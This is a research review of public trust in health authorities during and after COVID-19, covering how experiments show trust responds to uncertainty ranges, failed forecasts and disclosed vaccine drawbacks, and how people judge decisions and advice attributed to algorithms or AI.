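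The researchers made two comparisons to check whether something else had made people gloomier that week. People in Scotland and Wales, who were rating their own governments, showed no similar drop, so a cause common to all of Britain, such as weariness with lockdown, is unlikely. In England, confidence in the health service and in access to food and medicine held steady, so people had not simply lost hope about the pandemic.

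England was also easing its lockdown sooner than Scotland and Wales, which could have lowered confidence in England alone. Confidence fell after the government announced its plans on 10 May, but it had been stable or rising slightly for almost two weeks when the story broke. The timing is therefore good evidence that the scandal caused the later fall. The evidence that it changed behaviour is weaker. Compliance was already declining everywhere, and although the gap between England and the other two nations widened over the next three weeks, the different rules could have contributed.

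One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2020) thought the Cummings affair might have been a "last straw", because trust was already lower in England. *Pandemic and Partisan Polarisation* compared how supporters of different parties rated the government and found that the affair had mixed effects, which it suggests may help explain how Cummings kept his job. *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19* analysed answers that people wrote in their own words, and found that many of those who had lost confidence blamed him by name without being prompted. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that Baroness Hallett, the chair of the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, later concluded that allegations of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers had undermined public confidence.

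Trust in the government in England recovered for a time in early 2021. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* links this rise to the vaccine rollout, which most people thought the government had handled well. By December 2021, however, only about a third of the panel trusted the government. People who thought the measures went too far or not far enough were much less trusting than those who thought they were about right. Nearly four times as many people thought the measures did not go far enough as thought they went too far, so loosening them would have been a poor way to win trust.

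The clarity of the government's communications made an even bigger difference. Among people who found them very clear, 79% trusted the government, compared with 3% of those who found them not at all clear. Some of that gap must exist because people who already distrust a government are less likely to give its announcements a fair hearing.

### Denmark, Germany and their neighbours

Health authorities in several other European countries kept far more trust than their governments did. *Political trust in the handling of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kallemose, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,619 people in Denmark and 2,633 in Sweden in April 2021. In Denmark, 83% had high trust in how the health authority had handled the pandemic, and 61% in how the government had. In Sweden, the figures were 74% and 42%. Denmark had closed schools and borders early, while Sweden relied at first on voluntary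 advice, so a health authority could keep most people's trust under either approach.

In Denmark, trust in the health system and parliament rose during the emergency and then fell. PwC's *Tillidsbarometeret 2023* (2023), an annual survey by a consultancy, gave the health system a trust score of 64 in 2019, 73 in 2021 and 67 in 2023, still above its 2019 level. Parliament's score rose from 49 to 57 in the first year of the pandemic but had fallen to 47 by 2023, below where it started.

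In *COVID-19 høring* (Petersen, 2023), the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen told the Danish parliament that trust in epidemic management had fallen, in Denmark and elsewhere, because of the psychological and social burdens of lockdowns, and that it fell most among the people who felt those burdens most. A health authority could therefore be honest and give clear, accurate advice throughout, and still lose the trust of a student who spent a year alone in one room. National averages can hide such people. TrygFonden's *Tryghedsmåling 2022* (2022) found strong support for the Danish handling of the pandemic and high trust in politicians, except among the unvaccinated.

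Trust in the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's main public health institute, started at a similarly high level. Eitze, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021) analysed 18,874 responses from March to August 2020 in *Vertrauen der Bevölkerung in staatliche Institutionen im ersten Halbjahr der Coronapandemie*. Respondents trusted the institute and science in general more than any other body they rated, and trust in the institute slipped only slightly over those months. Some of the authors worked for the institute, but later results from the same project are consistent with theirs. In late 2022, COSMO (2022) reported that trust in the institute had declined slightly over the whole pandemic. By then, only 28.8% of people trusted the federal government, and 52.3% had little trust in it.

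Norwegians also directed more of their criticism at the government than at the health authorities, according to researchers at the University of Oslo. The researchers suggest that low death rates, broad political support for the measures and the authorities' willingness to admit uncertainty all helped.

The pattern may exist because the agencies gave advice while ministers took the blame for closures. Kallemose and colleagues add that party loyalty probably affects trust in a government more than trust in a health agency, which depends more on performance. This no longer describes the United States. Once people believe that politicians are writing the health agency's advice, they have less reason to trust the agency more than the politicians.

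### Doctors and local health departments

Confidence in some American health bodies also recovered. Melchinger and colleagues found that high confidence in local health departments rose by 19 points between 2022 and 2024, ending 6 points above its level in February 2020. In the Harvard survey of 2022, people trusted the CDC mainly for its scientific expertise, but their trust in state and local departments had more to do with direct, compassionate care. This may explain the recovery, since disputes about scientific evidence, such as the evidence for masks, are less likely to damage trust based on care.

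People may well have lost faith in the medical profession while continuing to trust their own doctor, and familiarity may also explain this difference. Confidence in people's own doctors was only 6 points lower in 2024 than in early 2020, but *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, based on 443,455 US adults, found that trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. The questions and samples behind these two findings differ.

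Trust in the recommendations of local health departments had recovered, but it fell from 82% to 70% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. For state departments, it fell from 80% to 66%. Both were still trusted much more than the CDC. A new health secretary does not change who runs a county clinic, so the most likely explanation is that distrust of the federal agencies spread to other bodies that do similar work.

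### What this means for an AI system

Distrust that spreads from one health body to another could also spread to the tools they use. People would then judge a new AI system largely by how much they trust the health authority using it. None of these polls tested this, but there is some indirect evidence for it.

In *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom*, Rose, Reid and colleagues (2025) analysed government surveys of 4,320 people in 2022 and 4,232 different people in 2023. They measured trust in health institutions, in other institutions and in AI. People who had more trust in one of these also tended to have more trust in the others. From 2022 to 2023, trust in health institutions rose but trust in AI stayed level.

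The first result supports the inference, but the second counts against a simple version of it, because restoring trust in a health service may not raise trust in AI. Neither result settles the matter, because the questions about AI covered its expected effects on society, jobs, healthcare and daily life, but not whether respondents would rely on an AI system used by a particular health authority.

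The complaints about the CDC are another reason to expect its reputation to affect how people respond to its use of AI. Its staff already use an AI tool to search and summarise research. Someone who believes that leaders' personal beliefs determine the recommendations has no reason to be reassured by that tool, since the same leaders can choose what to ask it and which answers to publish. Someone else could welcome the software as less political than the officials. An experiment could show which reaction is more common by giving people the same AI forecast, attributed to either the CDC or their local health department, and asking whether they would act on it.

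## What happens to trust when a model is uncertain or wrong?

People's opinions of a health authority and of its forecasts can influence each other. All forecasts are uncertain, and some turn out badly wrong. If modellers expect 5,000 deaths but think anything from 3,000 to 9,000 is plausible, an official has to choose between announcing one number and the whole range.

Admitting uncertainty may cost some support immediately, if people take it as a reason to ignore the advice. Hiding it may cost more later, if the authority sounded sure and was wrong. Let c be the trust an authority loses at once by admitting uncertainty, b the extra trust it loses when a confident forecast fails, and p the probability of failure. On trust alone, openness is the better policy when

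p · b > c

Disclosing a model's uncertainty can reduce trust immediately, while hiding it can reduce trust later if the forecast fails. If one forecast in three fails, disclosure preserves more trust overall as long as the immediate loss is less than a third of the later one. Experiments have produced fairly good estimates of the immediate loss and rougher estimates of the later one.

### Five experiments on COVID-19 models

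The best-known evidence that openness about uncertainty can reduce trust comes from Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. In May and June 2020, they ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Participants read different short texts about COVID-19 models, and the researchers compared their trust in science and their support for policies based on it.

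Some of the texts used in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* (Dolan, 2020) differed in who criticised the models. One said that "some Democratic Governors have questioned the accuracy" of the models, and another attributed the same doubts to Republican governors. Democratic criticism reduced support for science, but Republican criticism did little harm and even seemed to make Democratic participants keener on science and on using the models. Republican support for the science also had little effect.

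The researchers found much the same with real quotations from Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, and John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas. After participants read a remark in which Cuomo played down forecasting, their support for using the models dropped by 13%, and their support for science in general fell too. Kriner suggests that people already expected Republicans to criticise the models, so another Republican critic told them nothing new. He thinks criticism from a Democrat was more believable because it went against his own party.

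If Kriner is right, the effect depends on which party people expect to defend the health authorities, and that has changed since 2020. By spring 2026 Republicans trusted the CDC's recommendations far more than Democrats did. A Republican governor who questioned a CDC forecast might now do more damage than a Democrat who did the same, though that is a guess from the theory. However, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021), in *Partisan endorsement experiments do not affect mass opinion on COVID-19*, ran a similar experiment in March 2020 and found that political messages did not influence opinion.

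Other texts in Kreps and Kriner's experiments differed in how certain the projections sounded. Texts that presented a terrible outcome as inevitable won more support than texts that acknowledged nuance and uncertainty. Participants who saw future deaths estimated as a range also had less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. Kreps and Kriner thought a range might be "more intellectually honest" but concluded that it eroded public confidence.

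The gain in support from sounding certain may not last. Participants reacted badly when they read that the death toll was worse than an earlier estimate, and such reversals could even reduce trust in science. Kriner warned that catastrophic messages might rally the public at first but do harm later, when new data contradicted them. Kreps advised acknowledging that models are simplifications and give only a best estimate.

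These results suggest that both c and b are above zero, which is why officials face a dilemma. The case for openness depends on whether people take bad news better when they have seen a range beforehand, but the experiment on reversals could not show this because it tested people only once.

### A range or a vague warning

How much trust people immediately lose in a source that admits uncertainty depends heavily on the wording. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants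 read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures.

On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Researchers usually treat 0.2 as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. Trust in the people behind the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the sentence and hardly at all with the range. People's views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

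The team then repeated the test in an article about unemployment on the live BBC News website. The 1,531 readers who took part noticed the range and thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

Unemployment is a less alarming subject than a pandemic, and its figures describe the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, came much closer to Kreps and Kriner's question. In May 2020 they showed 2,309 UK adults either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the following week. The forecast, from modellers at Imperial College London, was about 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Even this wide range did not significantly lower trust in the number or in the people who produced it. A vague sentence about the uncertainty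 lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

American politics seems unlikely to explain the different results. Kerr and colleagues also tested a current hospitalisation rate on 10,519 people in 12 countries, including 702 Americans, and the effect of a range on trust varied little between countries. The results may differ because Kreps and Kriner asked about scientists in general, while Kerr's team asked about whoever had produced one number. The British forecast experiment could also have missed a small effect.

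Later reviews support the more optimistic result. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source, either across all the studies or among the seven with the soundest designs. Individually, 23 of the 28 found no effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that numerical uncertainty made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.15 standard deviations, without making the communicator less credible. This could reconcile much of the evidence, since a range may make a message a little less persuasive without reducing trust in the messenger.

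The average effect of uncertainty on trust can be near zero because people react in opposite ways. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) argue in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that reactions depend on what people already believe. They predicted that people would lose trust when told that evidence they agreed with was uncertain. A supporter of school closures might therefore dislike a wide range around a forecast that justifies the closures. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern for immigration, so it may not hold for every subject.

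Openness about uncertainty can increase trust. In an American experiment on sea-level rise, adding a best and a worst case to the most likely estimate raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points (Stanford News, 2019). Disagreement among experts damages trust more than a margin of error does, so a health authority may lose more trust when two modelling teams argue in public than when one team publishes a wide range.

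For a numerical range, c is probably close to zero. The main reason for caution is that most of the studies in the 2026 review used fictitious communicators. People who read an invented agency's estimate in an online survey have no history with that agency, and they don't risk having their business closed because of its forecast.

### When an estimate proves too optimistic

Measuring b requires a two-stage experiment in which people first see an estimate, with or without its uncertainty, and then learn that it was wrong. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, reports such an experiment with 2,165 UK adults in December 2020, as the country's vaccination programme was beginning. Participants read about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its safety or effectiveness, some saw the estimate with a range, and others also read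 why an exact figure was impossible.

The range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was a drop of 0.16 points on a seven-point scale in how safe people thought the vaccine was. This drop appeared only when the researchers explained the range, perhaps because the explanation mentioned side effects that might emerge later.

Later in the same survey, participants received an update that was worse than the estimate but just inside the range. The rate of serious side effects, for example, rose from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Among people who had read about effectiveness, those who had seen a range were now more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the single figure. The difference for safety was similar but not quite statistically significant. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say that they had expected the update,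 which supports the idea that the range had prepared them for bad news. The benefit was modest, and it mostly did not extend to how safe or effective they thought the vaccine was.

That experiment measured willingness to act. Two others measured trust directly:

- Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people a fictitious announcement that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Some versions expressed no uncertainty. Others expressed it without giving a reason, or blamed the small number of people vaccinated so far or the difficulty of tracking patients. When new evidence contradicted the announcement, the health authority lost less trust if it had expressed uncertainty. Explaining the uncertainty did no apparent harm, as Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) reports.
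- Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found a similar benefit among 328 UK adults. Trust in the government fell after people learned that a vaccine was less effective than it had announced, but it fell less if the announcement had been uncertain.

Being wrong may also make people doubt a scientist's honesty. For *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, researchers in Germany collected real statements that scientists had made about COVID-19. In a small pretest, people who read statements that had turned out to be mostly wrong trusted science 0.74 standard deviations less than people who read correct ones, and rated it lower on integrity as well as expertise. Part of the gap could have come from the correct statements raising trust. The paper found no sign that the change in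 trust altered people's intentions to protect themselves, so a single error may damage a reputation more than it reduces compliance.

An authority can also warn people in advance that its advice will change. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which changes to COVID-19 guidance damaged experts' credibility less if participants had first read that change was normal and a sign of scientific progress. Reassurance given alongside the uncertainty may work less well. In a Spanish experiment about an imaginary flu outbreak, uncertain language lowered trust in the health ministry even when the message added that knowledge of health risks is never perfect.

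Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when an authority communicates uncertainty repeatedly. This is a serious gap because a health authority may publish a new forecast every week during a long epidemic. People might learn to read the uncertainty ranges, or they might conclude after many forecasts that nobody knows anything.

### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Being open about a known drawback is harder than being open about uncertainty, because the drawback may be a good reason to refuse. Petersen, Bor and colleagues studied this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, before most people could get a dose. Their preregistered experiments involved more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some participants read a plain statement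 that a hypothetical vaccine was, for example, less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. Others read vague reassurance, such as that its side effects were "acceptable".

Stating the vaccine's drawbacks plainly made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance either, and it left people with less trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that the plain statements reduced acceptance only slightly more than the vague ones did.

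The p · b > c rule cannot settle this case because it covers only trust. Fewer vaccinations in the middle of a wave could mean more deaths that month, even if the authority gains trust for the next emergency. But someone who wants a vaccine less after learning that it is less effective than they had assumed has understood the message, so the fall in acceptance is not simply a failure of communication. An authority that wants to prevent this fall by being vague is asking for trust it does not deserve.

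The trade-off is smaller when the product is good. In April 2021, when the UK's vaccination programme was well under way, British researchers compared a persuasive message about COVID-19 vaccines with one that set out benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers found the balanced message just as trustworthy, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

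Those doubters are the people an authority most needs to reach. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, 91% blamed incomprehensible communication and 61% felt that key information was missing. These results are consistent with the experiments but are weaker evidence, because people don't always know why they hold an opinion.

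### When a warning prevents what it predicted

People's response to a forecast of deaths can change the outcome, which is not a problem for a vaccine estimate. Suppose modellers project 10,000 deaths in a region over three months if nobody takes any action. The government closes bars and bans large gatherings, many residents stay at home, and 1,500 people die. A critic could say the model was wrong by 8,500 deaths.

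The figure of 10,000 deaths came from a scenario without closures, though, so the actual toll should be compared with a scenario that assumed them. The same modellers did well if they projected between 1,200 and 2,200 deaths with closures, but badly if they projected between 4,000 and 6,000, in which case their figure of 10,000 is also suspect. A projection that leads people to prevent the projected outcome is sometimes called self-defeating. Austin's overestimate of hospital demand in January 2021 may have been a mild case of this.

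This is also a convenient excuse for a bad model. The number of deaths the measures prevented is

deaths prevented = deaths without action − deaths with the measures

and only the last term is observable. The same 1,500 deaths are compatible with very different accounts of what happened:

| Deaths if nobody had acted | Deaths the measures prevented | The projection of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,500 | Correct |
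| 4,000 | 2,500 | 2.5 times too high |
| 1,500 | 0 | Almost 7 times too high |

Experts have some ways to tell these apart. They can check the model against data from the first days, before the measures could have had any effect. They can also look at similar regions that acted later, or put people's actual movements into the model and see whether it produces something close to 1,500. A resident whose bar has closed can't easily run these checks and has to trust the experts.

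Publishing a range would not help much here. Even if the modellers had given a range of 7,000 to 14,000 deaths for the scenario without action, 1,500 would have fallen far outside it. Such a range covers uncertainty about the virus but not about what people will do. In Stedtnitz and colleagues' experiment, the bad news surprised people less because it fell inside the range they had seen. To get the same protection against surprise, an authority would have to publish the scenarios with and without action side by side before deciding. The UT Austin modellers' three holiday scenarios came close to this.

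It is uncertain whether this would protect trust, because the experiments on reversals and vaccine updates mostly tested news that was worse than expected. When a predicted disaster does not happen, people may forgive the forecast because the news is good. They may also decide that the closures were never necessary. In 2022, the Americans with the least trust in health agencies already complained that recommendations had gone too far.

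### From epidemic models to AI systems

The findings about ranges probably apply to AI forecasts. In van der Bles and colleagues' first experiment, the numbers came from an unnamed "official report" and participants knew nothing about how they were produced, so their reaction to the range did not depend on the method. The range still has to reflect the actual uncertainty, and a system trained only on mild influenza seasons may give one that is much too narrow for a severe season.

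A research summary written by a language model usually has no uncertainty range. The easiest substitute is a notice that the text may contain errors, but this resembles the vague sentence that reduced trust the most in the experiments. A measured error rate might work better. If staff found false statements in six of the 200 summaries they checked, the authority could publish that figure.

AI systems may be at the greatest disadvantage when their operators have to explain a failure. When an epidemic model projects 10,000 deaths and 1,500 people die, its modellers can change the assumed rate of contact and run it again to test whether changed behaviour explains the gap. An AI system that learned patterns from past hospital admissions may have no input that represents closing bars. Its operators would then struggle to show whether the measures worked or the system was wrong, and the public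 would find it hard to tell whether "people acted on our warning" was an explanation or an excuse. This problem does not apply to every use of AI. Google researchers used an AI system for COVID-19 forecasting that wrote programs, which experts can at least read and rerun.

The public may care less about explanations than experts do. In the vaccine experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues, giving a range protected people's willingness about as well without an explanation as with one. But those explanations came before the failure and were easy to follow, for example that the trial had tested a limited sample. Hearing afterwards that nobody knows why a system was wrong could be much more damaging.

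An invented study in an AI-written summary would be a different kind of error from a poor forecast, because no uncertainty range could have prepared people for it and they could reasonably blame the officials who published the summary without checking it. The closest evidence is the German pretest, in which wrong statements lowered people's ratings of science's integrity, but those statements came from human scientists. People might be more forgiving if the mistake came from software, or less forgiving because officials had relied on software.

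## Do people accept a decision less when an algorithm makes it?

When a vaccine is scarce, an algorithm might correctly apply a rule that counts only the risk of infection and put prisoners ahead of teachers. People might object to the order itself or to the fact that an algorithm chose it. A survey experiment in Germany tried to separate these two objections in the spring of 2021, when most Germans were still waiting for a dose.

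### Teachers or prisoners first

Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy*, surveyed 1,602 adults between 26 March and 12 April 2021. Each participant read one of four short scenarios, chosen at random. The vaccination plan in the scenario came from either STIKO, the expert commission that recommends vaccine priorities in Germany, or a computer system, and it put either teachers or prisoners first. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups' answers should come from the scenarios rather than the participants.

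Before reading the scenario, participants rated how they would feel about early vaccination for various groups. Teachers scored 4.31 out of 5 and prisoners 2.09. Participants also rated three statements about whether computer-based systems would be useful for distributing vaccines. The average was 2.88, just below the midpoint, so the German participants were roughly neutral on average. Each extra point of general trust in AI was associated with a usefulness rating 0.67 points higher.

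After the scenario, participants rated the legitimacy of the decision. Putting prisoners first lowered the average score from 3.34 to 2.68. This 0.66-point drop is clear, but it is less than a third of the 2.22-point gap in how much people liked the two options. Many participants apparently accepted a priority order they would not have chosen. The true loss of legitimacy may be smaller still, because two of the four statements in the score were "I agree with the decision" and "I am satisfied with the decision". Someone who thought the decision was wrong but properly made would have received only a middling score.

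Lünich and Kieslich expected trust to soften the blow, since people who trust a commission or a computer system might accept an unwelcome decision from it. Their estimate can be written as

legitimacy penalty = 0.66 − 0.02 · (trust − average trust)

where trust is the person's trust in whoever made the plan, on a scale from 1 to 5. The penalty would be about 0.62 points for someone with the highest possible trust and 0.70 for someone with the lowest. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). The margin of error leaves room for a softening of up to about 0.12 per point of trust, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

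In this experiment, people who trusted the plan's author rated the decision no more legitimate overall (−0.01, p = 0.73), although trust was associated with wanting to use an algorithm. A health authority that persuades people to trust its software might therefore do little to make them accept an unpopular ranking.

Lünich and Kieslich conclude that it did not matter whether a commission or an algorithm decided. The baseline legitimacy scores support this, at 3.39 for the commission and 3.36 for the algorithm. However, the model they used to compare the two appears to assume, rather than test, that the penalty for favouring prisoners was the same for both. They did test whether trust softened the penalty more for one than for the other, and found no significant difference (p = 0.34).

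The computer system may also have matched the commission easily because average trust in the commission was only slightly higher, at 2.93 compared with 2.77. People might object more if a health authority with a much better reputation handed a decision to software.

The scenarios were hypothetical and did not explain why either group should come first. An explanation, such as how fast the virus can spread in a prison, might have helped, and Lünich and Kieslich suggest testing this next. They also note that Germans are comparatively critical of such systems, and that their study did not include a low-stakes decision for comparison.

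### When people reject algorithms, and when they prefer them

The German result fits neither side of a long dispute. Some experiments have found algorithm aversion, a bias against even accurate algorithms. Others have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. Both sets of experiments are sound, and differences in their conditions explain much of the disagreement.

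People are most likely to be averse to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions* (Collins and Jones, 2023) describes an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts. Afterwards they preferred human judgement, even though they had seen the algorithm do better and stood to gain from accurate forecasts. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The German participants had seen no mistakes, unlike the people whom real vaccine formulas passed over at Stanford and in Bavaria.

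Whether people prefer an algorithm also depends on the human alternative. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's when estimating quantities or predicting which songs would become popular. This preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and professional forecasters followed the algorithm least. Lünich and Kieslich add that the preference vanished when the human adviser was an expert. A resident may therefore prefer a computer's forecast of hospital admissions to a neighbour's guess, but not to an epidemiologist's forecast.

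Trust also depends on the task. Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms most for tasks that seemed to be a matter of calculation, needed no emotional skill and had limited consequences. *Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) found that people considered human experts more morally trustworthy than an AI system but less capable. The evidence on high stakes is mixed, since Araujo and colleagues found that people rated automated decisions as more useful and fair than those of human experts when the consequences were serious.

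Setting vaccine priorities involves both calculations, such as estimating who is most likely to catch the virus, and moral choices, such as whether a prisoner should come before a teacher. The German experiment did not produce aversion to the computer, even though it involved a moral choice and the alternative was an expert commission. One likely reason is that no participant had to choose between the commission and the computer.

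### Choosing an adviser or judging a decision

People who can choose between a human and an AI system usually choose the human, at least for medical and moral questions. For *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, Frank, Elbæk and colleagues (2021) surveyed 566 people in Denmark and 602 in France in April and May 2020. When asked who should diagnose them in a hypothetical COVID-19 assessment, fewer than 10% in either country chose the AI system over a physician.

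The participants still had some trust in the AI system. On a scale from 0 to 1, Danes gave it an average trust score of 0.56 and the physician 0.76. The French averages were 0.63 for the AI system and 0.85 for the physician. A moderate gap in trust can lead a large majority to choose the physician, because anyone who trusts the physician even slightly more will pick the physician.

A preregistered experiment on ethical advice shows how much the answer depends on when people are asked. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) analyses responses from 642 of the 658 people recruited. The participants considered dilemmas that readers had sent to the New York Times ethics column. Each dilemma had advice from the columnist, a philosopher, and from the language model GPT-4, prompted to imitate his style.

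One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI system such as ChatGPT. They chose AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers with the sources named and preferred the AI answer in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same answers without knowing the sources and preferred the AI answer in 53.7% of cases.

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% suggests that people object less once they have seen good advice, just as they lose confidence after seeing a mistake, but part of it may come from a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first group said whom they would like to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. Only the comparison between the second and third groups is clean. There, naming the sources reduced the preference for AI answers by about 7 percentage points.

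In four of the 20 dilemmas, people liked the AI option less after reading the answers. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move unattended beach gear. For these, the columnist told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. People may also like a health authority's AI-written advice less if it lists considerations when they want an instruction.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people weigh the arguments before learning that AI wrote them, but warn that this raises questions of manipulation. For a health authority, the risk would outweigh the benefit. It might avoid a penalty of a few points at first, but people who later discovered the source could reasonably feel deceived.

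During an epidemic, residents rarely choose who makes a decision. They receive one list of vaccine priorities or one closure order. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) makes a similar point about public services, which people often have to use and pay for whether or not they want AI involved. Experiments in which each participant judges a single source are therefore a better guide to how the public would react than experiments that let participants choose between sources.

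### Labels on health advice

Similar experiments have found much smaller penalties for AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which someone asked for advice about diet, chest pain or freezing their eggs. Each participant read that the advice came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Across the conversations about diet and chest pain, participants rated the advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when it was attributed to the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT, so describing the AI as a medical specialist did not make its advice more credible.

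The content of the advice mattered about as much as the source. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46, while accurate advice that contradicted it scored 3.12. The gap was more than twice as wide for chest pain as for diet. Much pandemic advice is both urgent and counterintuitive, such as telling people who feel well to stay at home. An authority may therefore gain more by explaining surprising advice than by worrying about whether a person or an algorithm drafted it.

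The choices and the separate ratings use different scales, but the contrast is still clear:

| Study | What participants did | Human | AI or algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | Chose who should diagnose them | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| Meincke and colleagues, before reading any advice | Chose an adviser | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Meincke and colleagues, with sources named | Chose the more useful of two answers | 53.2% | 46.8% |
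| Landrum and colleagues | Rated the credibility of advice from one source | 3.53 out of 5 | 3.13 (AI nurse), 3.21 (ChatGPT) |
| Lünich and Kieslich | Rated the legitimacy of one decision | 3.39 out of 5 | 3.36 out of 5 |

Even the penalty that Landrum and colleagues measured may be larger than a health authority would see, because they excluded anyone who could not say where the advice came from. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, kept such people in. They gave 774 German adults short texts about nutrition written by ChatGPT, and added a note saying so for about half of the participants. Average trust was 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

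Only 159 of the 383 people who received the note remembered that the text had named a source, and 135 correctly said that the source was AI. Those who noticed the source trusted the text about as much as others did, but they were less willing to share it than those who missed the note (3.34 versus 3.83 out of 7). This comparison is weaker evidence than the main one because people with more education were more likely to notice the source.

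König and colleagues also asked participants to summarise the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend. Of the 569 people who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI. A label on official health advice could therefore satisfy a disclosure rule even if most of the people the advice eventually reaches never learn that AI was involved. The finding of no penalty is also limited, because the comparison was with a text that named no source. König and colleagues cite a study on vaccination in which naming an expert led to better ratings than naming AI or naming nobody.

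### People who distrust the human alternative

Some people may prefer AI even if people on average rate it lower. Frank and colleagues found that participants who trusted physicians less, or who felt a weaker sense of belonging with other people, were more likely to choose the AI system for a COVID-19 diagnosis. In Landrum's experiment, people who were sceptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health rated the AI nurse as more competent than other participants did. The correlation was weak, at 0.18, and did not appear for ChatGPT. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reports a similar pattern, but among only 55 Colombian students.

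People may also trust an institution less when it uses AI. Between July 2020 and April 2021, Collins and Jones asked Americans how far they trusted the people in charge of various institutions to do what is best for society. Some read about "American hospitals", for example, and others about hospitals that use AI systems. Mentioning AI lowered trust in hospital leaders from 4.38 to 4.02 out of 7 and in police leaders from 4.53 to 3.73. It raised trust in the leaders of government agencies, who had the lowest score to begin with, from 3.05 to 3.24.

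Collins and Jones call the increase puzzling and suggest that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI. The increase was small and only just statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated. The penalties are also not entirely about AI, since trust in company leaders fell slightly more when the researchers mentioned training against unconscious bias than when they mentioned AI. Perhaps any unfamiliar or disputed practice makes people wary.

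A health authority resembles both a hospital and a government agency, so we cannot predict from these results whether disclosing its use of AI would help or harm it. The effect may depend on its reputation. Local health departments, which many Americans still trust, might lose some goodwill, while a badly distrusted agency has less goodwill to lose.

### More trust in government, less sense of control

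British evidence suggests that praising a government's use of AI can raise trust while making people feel less in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the responses of 1,198 people, each of whom read three short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work. Others had AI doing routine tasks and emphasised the benefits. A further set described the same benefits but added one of three drawbacks:

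- officials could come to depend on the system and lose their own skills
- nobody could fully see how it reached its decisions
- people might be unable to challenge a decision effectively

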